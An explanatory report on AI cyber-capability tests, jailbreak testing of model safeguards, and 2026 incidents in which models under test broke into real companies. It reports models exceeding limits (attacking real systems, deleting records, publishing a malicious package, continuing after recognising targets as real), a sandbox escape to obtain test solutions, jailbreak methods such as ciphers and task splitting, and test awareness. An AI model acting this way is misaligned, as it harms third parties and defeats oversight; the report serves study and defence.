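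SiliconANGLE reported in 2025 that the British government used SOLVE and that Anthropic had used it to assess Claude 4. SOLVE cannot rate a task that requires finding an unknown flaw, because the expert must know the solution. The original version also excludes simulated network attacks. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* extends the method to them with ratings for gathering intelligence, avoiding detection, deceiving people and planning. Irregular warns that the single SOLVE+ score may mislead because two scenarios with the same score can require quite different abilities, so it recommends reading the separate ratings.

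Irregular also acknowledges that tasks may not be equally difficult for people and models, and its later results give some reason to suspect this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports on FrontierCyber, a set of 226 tasks on real products that Irregular sorts by predicted difficulty. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the hard tasks but only 30% of the medium ones, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol solved 17% of the hard tasks but only 14% of the easy ones. Irregular does not give the number of tasks at each level, so chance may explain part of these differences.

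### Range results from 2026

UK AISI tested models on The Last Ones and Cooling Tower in spring 2026. In November it tested a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra on Zero Energy, its hardest range so far. The table gives the runs in which a model completed the whole range, with 95% intervals calculated as above.

| Range | Model | Complete solves | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, first checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
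| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview, later checkpoint | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 72% to 100% |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 74% to 100% |

The later checkpoint of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones twice as many times as the first. But if the two were equally capable, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than a third of the time. The later checkpoint also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is additional evidence of improvement.

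Zero Energy is a range that simulates a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research. UK AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. It has stronger security controls than the earlier ranges and, unlike them, no planted attack route, according to UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The models started on a machine with network access but no login details for the company's systems. They had to gain administrative control of the company's research systems, which they demonstrated by recovering a secret belonging to the administrator's account.

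GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though UK AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different instructions. Both Astra models solved the range in every completed run (an unrelated fault cut short a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra). They formed hypotheses, tested them and built their own tools, which UK AISI had not seen models do in its ranges before. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, the one in the headline *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

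GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs against Zero Energy, which is strong evidence that it can defeat that network. But the interval of 74% to 100% for its success rate applies only to further attempts on the same network, because UK AISI ran all twelve attacks on one company.

Irregular's CyScenarioBench is more varied, with ten multi-stage scenarios. GPT-6 Astra averaged a 59% success rate, up from 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and succeeded at least once on nine of the ten. Irregular does not say how many runs it allowed per scenario, and more runs make at least one success more likely, so the figure of nine is hard to compare with other results.

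OpenAI's system card of 17 November rates GPT-6.2 Astra as Critical for computer security, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). UK AISI said its results supported this rating. Irregular, however, had concluded that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to attacks on "fully hardened targets", because the model solved none of the most difficult FrontierCyber tasks. The two findings are compatible, since UK AISI tested attacks on a simulated company network and Irregular tested attacks on real products. But they show that the rating depends on how well protected a target must be to count as hardened, which OpenAI's definition does not specify.

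### Limits of what a score shows

The Last Ones has no active defenders, and models are not penalized for setting off alarms. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them. Zero Energy had automated protection but no security team to investigate and respond, and a team might well notice an intrusion that lasts 15 hours. Results from Irregular's short tasks on evading detection suggest that the lack of defenders matters. GPT-6 Astra scored 52% on them and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 51%, even though Astra, the newer model, was much better at most other things.

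Other conditions made Zero Energy easier than intended. A configuration mistake let the models reach internal services without first breaking into the company's outer machines, so they started roughly where an attacker with an existing foothold would. UK AISI had turned off one of Windows' built-in protections because it did not work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, which gave the models fewer ways in but less to search. In the next version, UK AISI plans to test attacks from outside the network separately from attacks that start with a foothold.

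UK AISI nevertheless calls the results "a floor, not a ceiling", because better supporting software, a larger budget or human guidance might improve them. Its test did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker, which requires experiments with people. RAND's *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* describes a randomised trial for UK AISI, designed to find out how much access to AI helps less skilled attackers. In the trial, 157 participants attempted security challenges.

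Planted solutions also limit what a score can show. If a model fails a task with a planted route, the tester knows it missed something it could have found, but if it succeeds, it may have shown only that it can find the sort of weakness a designer would think to leave. Without a planted route, a success is more impressive but a failure is harder to interpret, because the task may have been impossible. GPT-6 Astra's failure on the most difficult FrontierCyber tasks doesn't show how close it came to solving them.

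Tests also lose their value when models solve nearly everything. Before April 2025 no model could complete UK AISI's expert-level tasks, and a year later Mythos Preview succeeded on them 73% of the time. It solved all six of the longest narrow tasks on every attempt, even with the 2.5-million-token limit. Without that limit, success rates are so high that UK AISI cannot calculate a time horizon. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 94% and GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Those scores are close, although GPT-6 Astra was more than twice as successful on the multi-stage scenarios. Replacing these tests takes time. UK AISI spent five months on Zero Energy and expected it to remain difficult for much longer than it did.

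A model may also behave differently if it suspects it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that Needham and colleagues (2025) found models can often tell when they are being tested, and that Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) found this ability grows with model size. Models may recognise a test without mentioning it, so *EvalDetectBench* (2026) treats what they write about being tested as a lower bound on what they recognise. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used a simple classifier on the internal activations of six models and could distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones in all six, though far from perfectly.

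Researchers disagree about how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites Knecht and colleagues (2026), who found that reasoning models' behaviour changes little when they say they are being tested. It also cites a case in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a model's alignment (how it behaves, rather than what it is able to do) because the model seemed to recognise the test. The problem is smaller for tests of attack ability, since the instructions often say that the exercise is a simulation. Suspicion then distorts the score mainly if the model deliberately performs badly. But if a model attacks a company it believes is simulated, the score shows only that it can attack and does not predict whether it would attack a company it believed was real.

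### The case for realism and its price

More realistic tests would reduce many of these limits. Internet access is the most difficult case. Irregular argues that real attackers rely on the internet, so a scenario without it can understate what a model would let them do. For a similar reason, UK AISI gave agents internet access to mirror an attacker's tools. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that the agents used this access against real systems in a small number of runs. The institute has since tightened its controls.

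The Astra models solved Zero Energy without internet access. When a model succeeds offline, the tester learns that it is dangerous without exposing anyone outside to it. Failures are harder to interpret, because the tester cannot tell whether the model lacked the ability or only information that any attacker could look up. Testers could therefore save internet access for investigating failures, where it is most useful.

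Anthropic says that ranges commonly include realistic details because testers want to know what a model could do in real settings. These details also leave fewer clues that would reveal the test. However, because targets inside the simulation look real, a model that has left it will find it harder to recognise a real company and stop.

Testers can instead gain realism by working on real systems under their own control. UK AISI spent two weeks using models to look for configuration mistakes in a staging copy of its own research platform, and fixed several problems they found. FrontierCyber uses current software and hardware that anyone can buy or download. On these tasks, GPT-6 Astra found several previously unknown flaws, including one in a widely used database system and one in an up-to-date mobile device. Other people were still using these products, so Irregular began reporting the flaws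 to those responsible for the products and left the technical details out of its published results.

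## How testers attack a model's safeguards

Some testers pose as a malicious user who wants help that the developer intends the model to refuse, such as a working attack program or advice on making a biological weapon. Others pose as a stranger who tries to make somebody else's agent act against its user. They want to find a way past the safeguards before a criminal does, and to measure how much effort it takes.

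### The layers of protection

Unusual wording can get past a model's trained refusals, so developers add classifiers. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage system. The two products share weights, but Fable 5, the version for the general public, has extra safeguards against misuse in computer security and biology. In the first stage, a small program called a probe screens the model's activations in every conversation. In the second, a separate language model checks the exchanges that the probe flags as suspicious, and the results from both stages determine whether the system blocks them. On most of Anthropic's products, an older model then answers the blocked request.

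Other safeguards apply to accounts. OpenAI sets stricter limits for users it considers higher risk, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic keeps Fable customers' data for 30 days to investigate jailbreaks, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Developers can also ban an account, which limits how long an attacker can keep trying.

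Computer security is a difficult area to safeguard because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Anthropic wants Fable 5 to help people repair known flaws but not write ransomware. Other tasks, such as searching for flaws in a program, can serve either attack or defense. Anthropic deliberately blocks many requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. Some jailbreaks unlock only requests within this margin and obtain nothing dangerous. The margin also means that legitimate users get more refusals.

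An agent also needs protection from the text it reads while working. An attacker may plant instructions in a web page or an email, which is called prompt injection. When the agent opens the page or email, the planted instructions enter the same stream of input as the user's. If the agent follows them, the attacker has hijacked it. Checks on the user's account are little help because the user is the victim.

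### Kinds of weakness

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) lists weaknesses that the two government institutes found in the company's classifiers. Some attacks used prompt injection against the classifiers. Others disguised a forbidden request with a cipher, or broke it into pieces that looked harmless. The institutes also built software that refined a weak attack until it became a universal jailbreak.

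Disguises work when the model can interpret text that the classifier cannot. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack if the developer does not also improve its monitors, as the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* points out.

Other weaknesses are in the product around the model. UK AISI found configuration mistakes in OpenAI's products that let harmful content in or out without triggering any check. Testers can find such gaps only by attacking the complete product, since each classifier may work correctly on the text it receives.

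### Attack, report, repair and retest

Testing safeguards usually takes several rounds. The developer gives testers access, and the testers attack the safeguards and privately report any weaknesses they find so that nobody else can use them. The developer then repairs the weaknesses and the testers try again. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both published accounts of such work with CAISI and UK AISI.

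OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025) describes how UK AISI began attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. The work continued through the releases of ChatGPT Agent in July and GPT-5 in August. OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of its safeguards, helpful-only models, its internal rules on biological misuse and the written reasoning of its monitoring models. It also turned off account bans and some protections so testers could attack one part of the system at a time.

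The two teams met about once a week, and UK AISI submitted more than a dozen detailed reports of vulnerabilities. OpenAI responded to some by changing the product's engineering, to others by correcting how it enforced its policies, and to others by training its classifiers further. It did not say how long these repairs took.

CAISI's work on ChatGPT Agent shows how an attacker can combine weaknesses in different layers of a system. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, and later attacked the released product. It found two flaws in conventional software, with help from ChatGPT Agent itself. At first CAISI thought the flaws were useless to an attacker because other protections stood in the way, but it then got past those protections by hijacking the agent. OpenAI repaired the flaws in one day, which is the only repair time given in either company's account.

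Anthropic gave the institutes versions of its system ranging from unprotected to fully protected. Testers could develop an attack on a less protected version and then adapt it to more protected ones. Anthropic patched some of the flaws they found. For one universal jailbreak, it restructured the safeguards instead, because a patch would have stopped that attack but not others like it. Anthropic did not report the total number of flaws or how long the repairs took.

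The governments added little to these accounts. NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025) refers readers to the companies' posts for details. The UK AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* confirms that the institute had non-public tools and information about the safeguards, but gives no results. The published figures therefore come from the companies whose products were tested.

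### Measures of strength

UK AISI measures how long an expert needs to find a universal jailbreak. It counts an attack only if the answers are nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards, because inaccurate answers are little help to a criminal. In tests of two systems released six months apart, the expert needed 10 minutes to break one with a publicly known method and more than seven hours to break the other, which required a new attack.

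These times depend on the attacker's skill and vary greatly between subjects. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) gives 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Davies also reports that open-weight systems are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. More capable models are not reliably better protected. In data from a public attack competition, general ability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. UK AISI attributes the differences mostly to how much work developers put into their defences.

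Testers can also measure how often attacks succeed. On OpenAI's own set of jailbreak tests for computer security, GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. The share that got past refusal therefore fell from 41% to 8.5%. But attackers can try repeatedly. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance, the probability of at least one success in 20 attempts would be

1 − 0.915²⁰ ≈ 0.83

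Real attempts are not independent, but the calculation shows why developers also need classifiers and account bans. A refusal rate describes only one layer.

The effort needed to find a jailbreak doesn't show how much harm it could do. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale for jailbreaks with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. Assessors score how far a jailbreak takes attackers beyond their existing tools, how many different tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to turn it into an attack, and how easily others could obtain it. The scores add up to a level from 0 to 4, which assessors may raise but not lower.

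A jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability is rated level zero, whatever its other scores. Anthropic gives the example of a model jailbroken to find Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software. This jailbreak would have been severe in December 2021, before other tools could find the flaw, but would now score zero because every scanner detects it.

### Results from 2026

Anthropic expected Fable 5's classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by leading experts. In June 2026, UK AISI developed a jailbreak in a few hours that produced answers to single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws. After about two more days, its attack sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of a malicious task, but could not reliably get it to complete long tasks. UK AISI warned against comparing these times with those from its other tests, because it had little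 time and had to adapt its methods to agents.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, published in September, reports three further outside tests. The table sets them beside UK AISI's interim results.

| Tester | Model | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two days | Answers to single questions, then parts of longer tasks |
| Trajectory Labs | Fable 5.1 | About 74 hours, over 6,500 requests | No universal jailbreak, and no complete exploit from Fable 5.1 alone |
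| 10a Labs | Fable 5.1 | Over 6,700 prompts | No output usable in an attack |
| Gray Swan's automated attacker | Fable 5.1 | 100 harmful and 100 dual-use queries | Useful answers to two dual-use queries |

Trajectory Labs, a company that tests AI systems, reported 11 possible breaks. Anthropic reviewed the transcripts and decided that one was permitted work because it involved finding and repairing a flaw. In the other ten, the testers had split a forbidden task into requests that Anthropic's policy allowed individually. Four of these led to a working exploit, but only with help from a weaker model. Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well without Fable 5.1, though it reports no test of this. If Anthropic is wrong, attackers could get help from Fable 5.1 that weaker models can't provide, without revealing their goal.

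Anthropic also uses a helpful-only model as an automated attacker. The attacker can send up to 400 requests to the protected model and receives feedback on which ones the safeguards blocked. It can also return to an earlier point in the conversation and try another approach. A program checks whether each attack achieved its goal. Fable 5.1 was more capable than Fable 5 but about as resistant to these attacks.

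The most disruptive finding came from Amazon researchers outside this programme, who got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code that exploited the flaw. The model went on sale on 9 June 2026. Three days later, after learning of the researchers' report, the US government restricted foreigners' access to it. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended the model for everyone.

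Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the jailbreak was minor because eight other models, some of them much weaker, could produce the same exploit. By 30 June, Anthropic had nevertheless trained a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases but also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming. According to Anthropic, CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and considered both extraordinarily strong. The government lifted its restrictions, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July.

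The case shows why a successful attack is hard to interpret without knowing how severe it is. Anthropic argued that if every narrow jailbreak justified a recall, no leading developer could release a model. The company had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but its comparison with other models is the right kind of evidence because it helps show what an attacker would gain.

### Testers who know the design

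The government testers at UK AISI could read the reasoning of OpenAI's monitor, study non-public details of the design and continue after a ban. OpenAI says real attackers can do none of this, so some of the flaws UK AISI found would have been much harder for them to discover. On this view, a list of a dozen flaws can make a product look more dangerous than it is.

The main argument for giving testers inside access is that it helps make up for their limited time. They have a few weeks, while attackers can keep trying for as long as the product exists. Anthropic found that its design documents let testers concentrate on promising areas and that classifier scores helped them refine their attacks. An informed team might find in days what would take outsiders months. But neither company reports giving the same task to a team without this access, so nobody knows how much time it saved. Secrecy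 also protects only against attacks that require inside knowledge, and UK AISI's ten-minute jailbreak used a method that was already public.

Informed testing is clearly better for finding flaws to repair. It is less suited to estimating the risk from ordinary criminals, but testers can partly correct for their advantages by counting the alarms they set off. Towards the end of UK AISI's work with OpenAI, developing a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and triggered many moderation flags. If bans had been in force, OpenAI would probably have stopped an attacker before the attack was ready. This is less reassuring when the attacker is a state that can use many accounts or steal the design documents. Developers could check the risk estimate by having a second team attack from ordinary accounts with every protection on.

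### Why a failed attack is weaker evidence

One successful attack proves that a way through exists. A failed attack proves only that particular testers did not find one with their methods and in the time they had. Gray Swan's automated attacker got no useful answers to 100 harmful queries. But if its true success rate were 3%, it would still fail on all 100 about one time in twenty:

0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05

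Even this limit applies only to that attacker and similar queries. Someone who invents a new technique might succeed on most of those queries, and could then share the technique with others.

Before Fable 5's release, governments, private testers and Anthropic's own staff spent thousands of hours attacking its safeguards. Anthropic said none had found a universal jailbreak, but it expected someone to find one eventually. By December 2025, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, which supports that expectation.

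Failures are more informative if testers can rule out other explanations. For its tests of Fable 5, Anthropic chose tasks that its older Opus 4.6 and 4.7 models could usually complete, so if Fable 5 failed at one, the safeguards were the likely reason. It also helps to know how hard the testers tried and whether they had broken comparable systems before.

Test results also depend on what counts as a break. In June Anthropic said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak for Fable 5, although UK AISI's method worked on single questions in several areas of computer security. Both can be true if a universal jailbreak must also work on long tasks. In September Anthropic said it had found no evidence of a "critical severity" jailbreak for Fable 5.1. This is a weaker claim, because a universal jailbreak that is very hard to discover might not be rated critical.

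## How models under test reached real companies through Irregular's environments

Between January and July 2026, models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into the systems of real organisations during security tests that Irregular had built. The models were supposed to attack invented organisations on a simulated network. That network was connected to the internet, and by the companies' own accounts nobody noticed until late July.

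### An open connection and a false instruction

The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve a hidden piece of data. Anthropic told the model in its prompts that it was in a simulation and had no internet access, but the machines could reach the internet. A model that came across a real company therefore had a reason to treat it as part of the exercise, especially since simulated targets also look real.

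Anthropic and Irregular both contributed to this error. Anthropic's prompt contained the false statement, and Irregular's environment had the open connection. Anthropic attributes the mismatch to a misunderstanding between the two companies and says both could have prevented the incidents, or made them less likely, by checking every path to the internet beforehand, watching the logs during the tests or reading the records more thoroughly afterwards.

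Later accounts differ on the misunderstanding. *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* (Sabin, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said that the developers and Irregular had not fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically allowed internet access. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said at a Bloomberg conference in November that Irregular had not configured the isolation controls for these tests, and cited time pressure. Both accounts could be true if Irregular's environments normally had internet access and staff had to turn it off for customers who wanted isolation. The difference matters for prevention because a checklist can catch a forgotten setting but can't resolve a disagreement about what the setting should be.

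Irregular's other mistake was in its malicious-employee scenario, where it overlooked a real domain with the same name as the fictional company. In the vast majority of runs the model stayed inside the simulation, but in a handful it went to the real domain. Irregular points out that nobody had told the model to do so, while Anthropic points out that the prompt set no limits on where it could look. The real site lacked several common protections, so it was easy for most leading models to break into.

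The open connection was a cause of all the incidents, but the shared name explains only some of them. Irregular says the issue "originated from a single evaluation scenario", but Anthropic reports that the three incidents it disclosed in July each involved a different scenario. In two of those three, the model reached organisations whose names had nothing to do with the exercise.

### Anthropic's four incidents

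Anthropic has disclosed the most, partly because it searched the most records. Its four incidents involved four models and seven runs, each with roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work. The models ran without the classifiers and monitoring that protect Anthropic's products. The models in the incidents disclosed in July had their usual safety training, so they were not helpful-only versions.

The earliest incident, in January 2026, involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, the model disabled its own target by giving it a network address that conflicted with another machine's, which made the exercise impossible to complete. It tried to abandon the task, but a flaw in the test setup prevented this. It then found the internet connection and got into an outside organisation's system, which it treated as part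 of the exercise. It gained administrator access, collected more credentials, changed account settings to make the system easier to reach, and read one person's personal information. The run ended only when the model used up its computing budget.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching its simulated target and then attacked the real company with the same name. The model extracted credentials and got into a database containing several hundred rows of live data, which Anthropic described in July as the most serious impact it had found. In September Anthropic added that the model had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records. In all four runs the model eventually wrote in its reasoning that the system was real, but it continued anyway. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise.

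Claude Mythos 5 harmed organisations it had not chosen as targets. It published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry for Python software, intending it for a fictional company's machines. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran the package in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of them was a scanner at a security company that routinely checks new packages for malware. The model obtained that company's credentials and used them to get into one of the company's databases. Early in the run, the model had written that publishing the package would be wrong if the internet was real, but it then concluded that it was still in a simulation and never revised that conclusion.

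The fourth was an internal research model that Anthropic has not named. It could not reach its simulated target, so it looked for alternatives on the internet, scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. Later in the run it worked out that the system was in an account unconnected to the exercise, concluded that the target was real, and stopped. Anthropic has since found that the model may have stopped by luck, because it usually continued the attack when researchers reran it from points in the same transcript.

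The research model was therefore the only one of the four that stopped because it recognised a real target. The early Opus 4.6 also tried to stop, but because it had found that it could not complete its task. In July Anthropic considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, but it revised that judgement in September after a longer analysis of the models' behaviour.

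### The separate attack on Hugging Face

Anthropic began looking for such incidents because OpenAI announced on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into Hugging Face. The attack came from an internal OpenAI test, though some press accounts attribute it to Irregular.

OpenAI says it ran the test in an environment where models could only install software packages, and only through an internal server. The models found flaws in OpenAI's research environment and in Hugging Face's systems, and combined them to obtain the test's solutions. These models had to break through a barrier to reach the internet, while the models in Irregular's tests used a connection that was already open. The Hugging Face attack is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can escape from a sandbox, while the Irregular incidents are stronger evidence that testers may not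 have a working sandbox at all.

The confusion probably arose because OpenAI disclosed two incidents within two weeks. In its disclosure about Irregular on 4 August, OpenAI (2026) said that the Hugging Face attack was separate, but news stories often discussed the cases together. For example, *Meta AI Model Hacks Another Company During Testing* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, compares Meta's incident with those at Anthropic and OpenAI. The only OpenAI incident it mentions is the Hugging Face attack, not the one in Irregular's environment. A reader who knew that Irregular was behind "the OpenAI incident" could easily assume that this meant the Hugging Face attack.

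### From 141,006 runs to 481 million transcripts

Anthropic started its review on Thursday 23 July. That day it found transcripts that suggested internet access and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. By the next day it had identified three incidents among 141,006 runs in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500. Irregular reports a similarly low rate across its customers, with incidents in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations, usually after hundreds of steps.

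Such a low rate helps explain why nobody noticed, but it does not make an incident unlikely over the thousands of simulations in a round of testing. If each had a one in 10,000 chance of reaching a real target, the probability of at least one incident in 5,000 simulations would be

1 − 0.9999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.39

Irregular's figure is an upper limit, so the true probability may be lower. The rate was probably much higher in the scenario with the shared name than in most others, and neither company has said how many times it ran that scenario.

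The July search missed the January incident involving Opus 4.6. Anthropic had wanted to disclose quickly and used an AI agent to search for the relevant transcripts. The agent overlooked a set of runs that also had internet access, so they were not among the 141,006. Anthropic's staff came across these runs in August while collecting transcripts for METR, which was preparing an outside investigation, and found the incident when they scanned them.

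Anthropic then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July, including records from many tests unrelated to computer security and from environments used in training. An automated scan looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts (just under 2%), which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

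This result is reassuring about very large gaps, but less so about small ones. Finding the four known incidents again was a useful check on the method, but four is a small number. A search that caught each serious incident with a probability of only 80% would still find all four about 41% of the time:

0.8⁴ ≈ 0.41

Anthropic also relied on its own model to judge the flagged transcripts, and its conclusion does not rule out less serious incidents. METR's investigation may be a more independent check. Anthropic agreed to give METR transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and to let employees share confidential information with it. The initial agreement runs for eight weeks, and the two organisations can extend it.

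Anthropic is the only one of the four developers to have described a search on this scale. Meta's security team reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, according to EconoTimes. OpenAI's disclosure relied on Irregular's investigation, which was not yet finished. Anthropic's larger number of incidents is weak evidence that its models were more likely to attack real companies, because Anthropic may have searched more thoroughly or run more of Irregular's tests.

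### What OpenAI, Meta and Google disclosed

Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July that OpenAI's models had reached the internet during its tests. As in Anthropic's case, the instructions said there was no internet access. One test used a fictional target whose name matched a real domain, and the model broke into the real website. It also found and used credentials for the site. By 4 August Irregular had identified no effect beyond the site's own data, but it had not finished its audit. OpenAI's disclosure also covered an incident at UK AISI, which had given its agents internet access on purpose.

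Meta's model was Muse Spark 1.1, which the company was testing before release. Mann reported for The Information, in *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*, that the model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. On 5 August Meta confirmed an incident to CBS News and blamed "a misconfiguration by Irregular" (*Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing*). According to EconoTimes' later summary of further findings from Meta, the test took place in early July, and the model obtained information and changed a website's database. Opus 4.7 also read and altered an outside organisation's data.

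After The Wall Street Journal reported the story, Google confirmed on 18 September that a Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May. The test again involved a fictional company with a real company's name. In a statement quoted in Xinhua's *Google's Gemini hacks 3 real companies in security test* (2026), Google said the model stopped once it determined that the systems belonged to real companies. Google also said that the incidents caused no damage and that it did not consider the model's behaviour misaligned. Kerns (2026) reports in *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* that the model retrieved no information from the three companies' systems. If so, Google's incidents were the least harmful of those at the four developers, though no outsider has published a check of the transcripts.

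These disclosures do not show how many organisations the models broke into. Counting one each for OpenAI and Meta, three for Google and four for Anthropic gives nine, plus the other owners of the 15 systems that ran the malicious package. But this total probably counts some victims more than once. Irregular says that models from a few of its customers attacked the domain with the shared name, so several companies' models may have broken into the same little-known site. None of the developers has named a victim, which protects the organisations but prevents anyone else from working out the number.

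### Who knew what, and when

The table combines the four developers' accounts with Irregular's. The last column shows who knew about the break-ins at that point, as far as these accounts reveal.

| Date in 2026 | Event | Who knew |
|---|---|---|
| January | An early Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | Nobody |
| April | Earliest of the runs that Anthropic disclosed in July | Nobody |
| May | Gemini breaks into three companies' systems | Nobody |
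| Early July | Muse Spark 1.1 changes a website's database | Nobody |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the separate attack on Hugging Face | Nobody |
| 23 July | Anthropic begins its review and stops its cybersecurity tests | Anthropic suspects a problem |
| 24 July | Anthropic identifies three incidents | Anthropic |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations, one of which it cannot yet reach | Irregular and two victims |
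| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Late July | Irregular notifies the other developers concerned | Google and Meta |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its three incidents and names Irregular | The public learns of Anthropic's incidents |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its incident | The public learns of OpenAI's |
| 5 August | Meta confirms its incident | The public learns of Meta's |
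| 7 August | Irregular declines to say whether other clients were affected | No change |
| August | Anthropic finds the January incident | Anthropic |
| September | Anthropic publishes the January incident | The public learns of the fourth Anthropic incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three break-ins | The public learns of Google's |

The victims appear not to have known either. The two organisations that Anthropic reached in July had not detected the intrusions. PyPI's security systems caught the malicious package, but Anthropic still had to tell PyPI's team about the incident. The January break-in went undiscovered for about seven months and came to light through Anthropic's transcripts rather than the victim's defences. If Anthropic had not kept and searched those transcripts, the organisation might never have learned that its credentials had been taken and its account settings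 changed.

The known incidents run from January to early July, so the connection was open for about half a year. Irregular says it fixed the problem on the day it learned of it. SecurityWeek reports that the model in January used the same route to the internet as a model in one of the later incidents, which suggests a single long-lasting fault rather than several similar ones. Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*, dates the incidents to May, but only Google's happened then.

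### Disclosure in stages

By 7 August, three developers had named Irregular, and Irregular had notified Google. That day Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, reported asking the company whether other clients had experienced the same problem. A spokesperson said that the investigation was continuing and that they could not "go into further details". They also said there were "no current open issues", but would not clarify whether this referred to faulty settings or to undisclosed incidents.

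Later that month, Irregular published its own account, saying it had waited for public comments from "all relevant customers" out of respect for their disclosure processes. Most readers would have concluded that every customer involved had already commented, but Google did not comment for several more weeks. Elsewhere in the post, Irregular wrote more cautiously that the timing had allowed "some of the relevant parties" to finish their processes. Irregular also reported that a model had gone to a different site with a somewhat similar name, which no developer had yet disclosed, but did not say whose model it was.

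Irregular had understandable reasons to let its customers speak first. Developers needed time to find out what their models had done. Even Anthropic, which had the transcripts and moved quickly, had to correct its account in September. Victims needed time to repair their systems before attackers learned they were vulnerable. Irregular might also have lost customers by naming them in public.

These reasons justify withholding victims' names and technical details for a while, but they are weaker reasons to withhold the number of developers involved. Irregular could have said that the same fault had affected a fourth customer, but it has so few large customers that this might have identified Google anyway. A few days after Martin's story, Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic and Google as Irregular's users, and two of the three had already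 disclosed incidents.

Constantin's main criticism is that the public learned about one supplier's fault through four separate announcements over seven weeks. People took the announcements for independent breakouts, which would have suggested that several developers were losing control of their models. A single badly configured environment points instead to poor management of a supplier. Constantin is right about the cause of the open connection, but that cause does not fully explain the models' behaviour. They did not all respond to the connection in the same way, and some continued after recognising that their targets were real.

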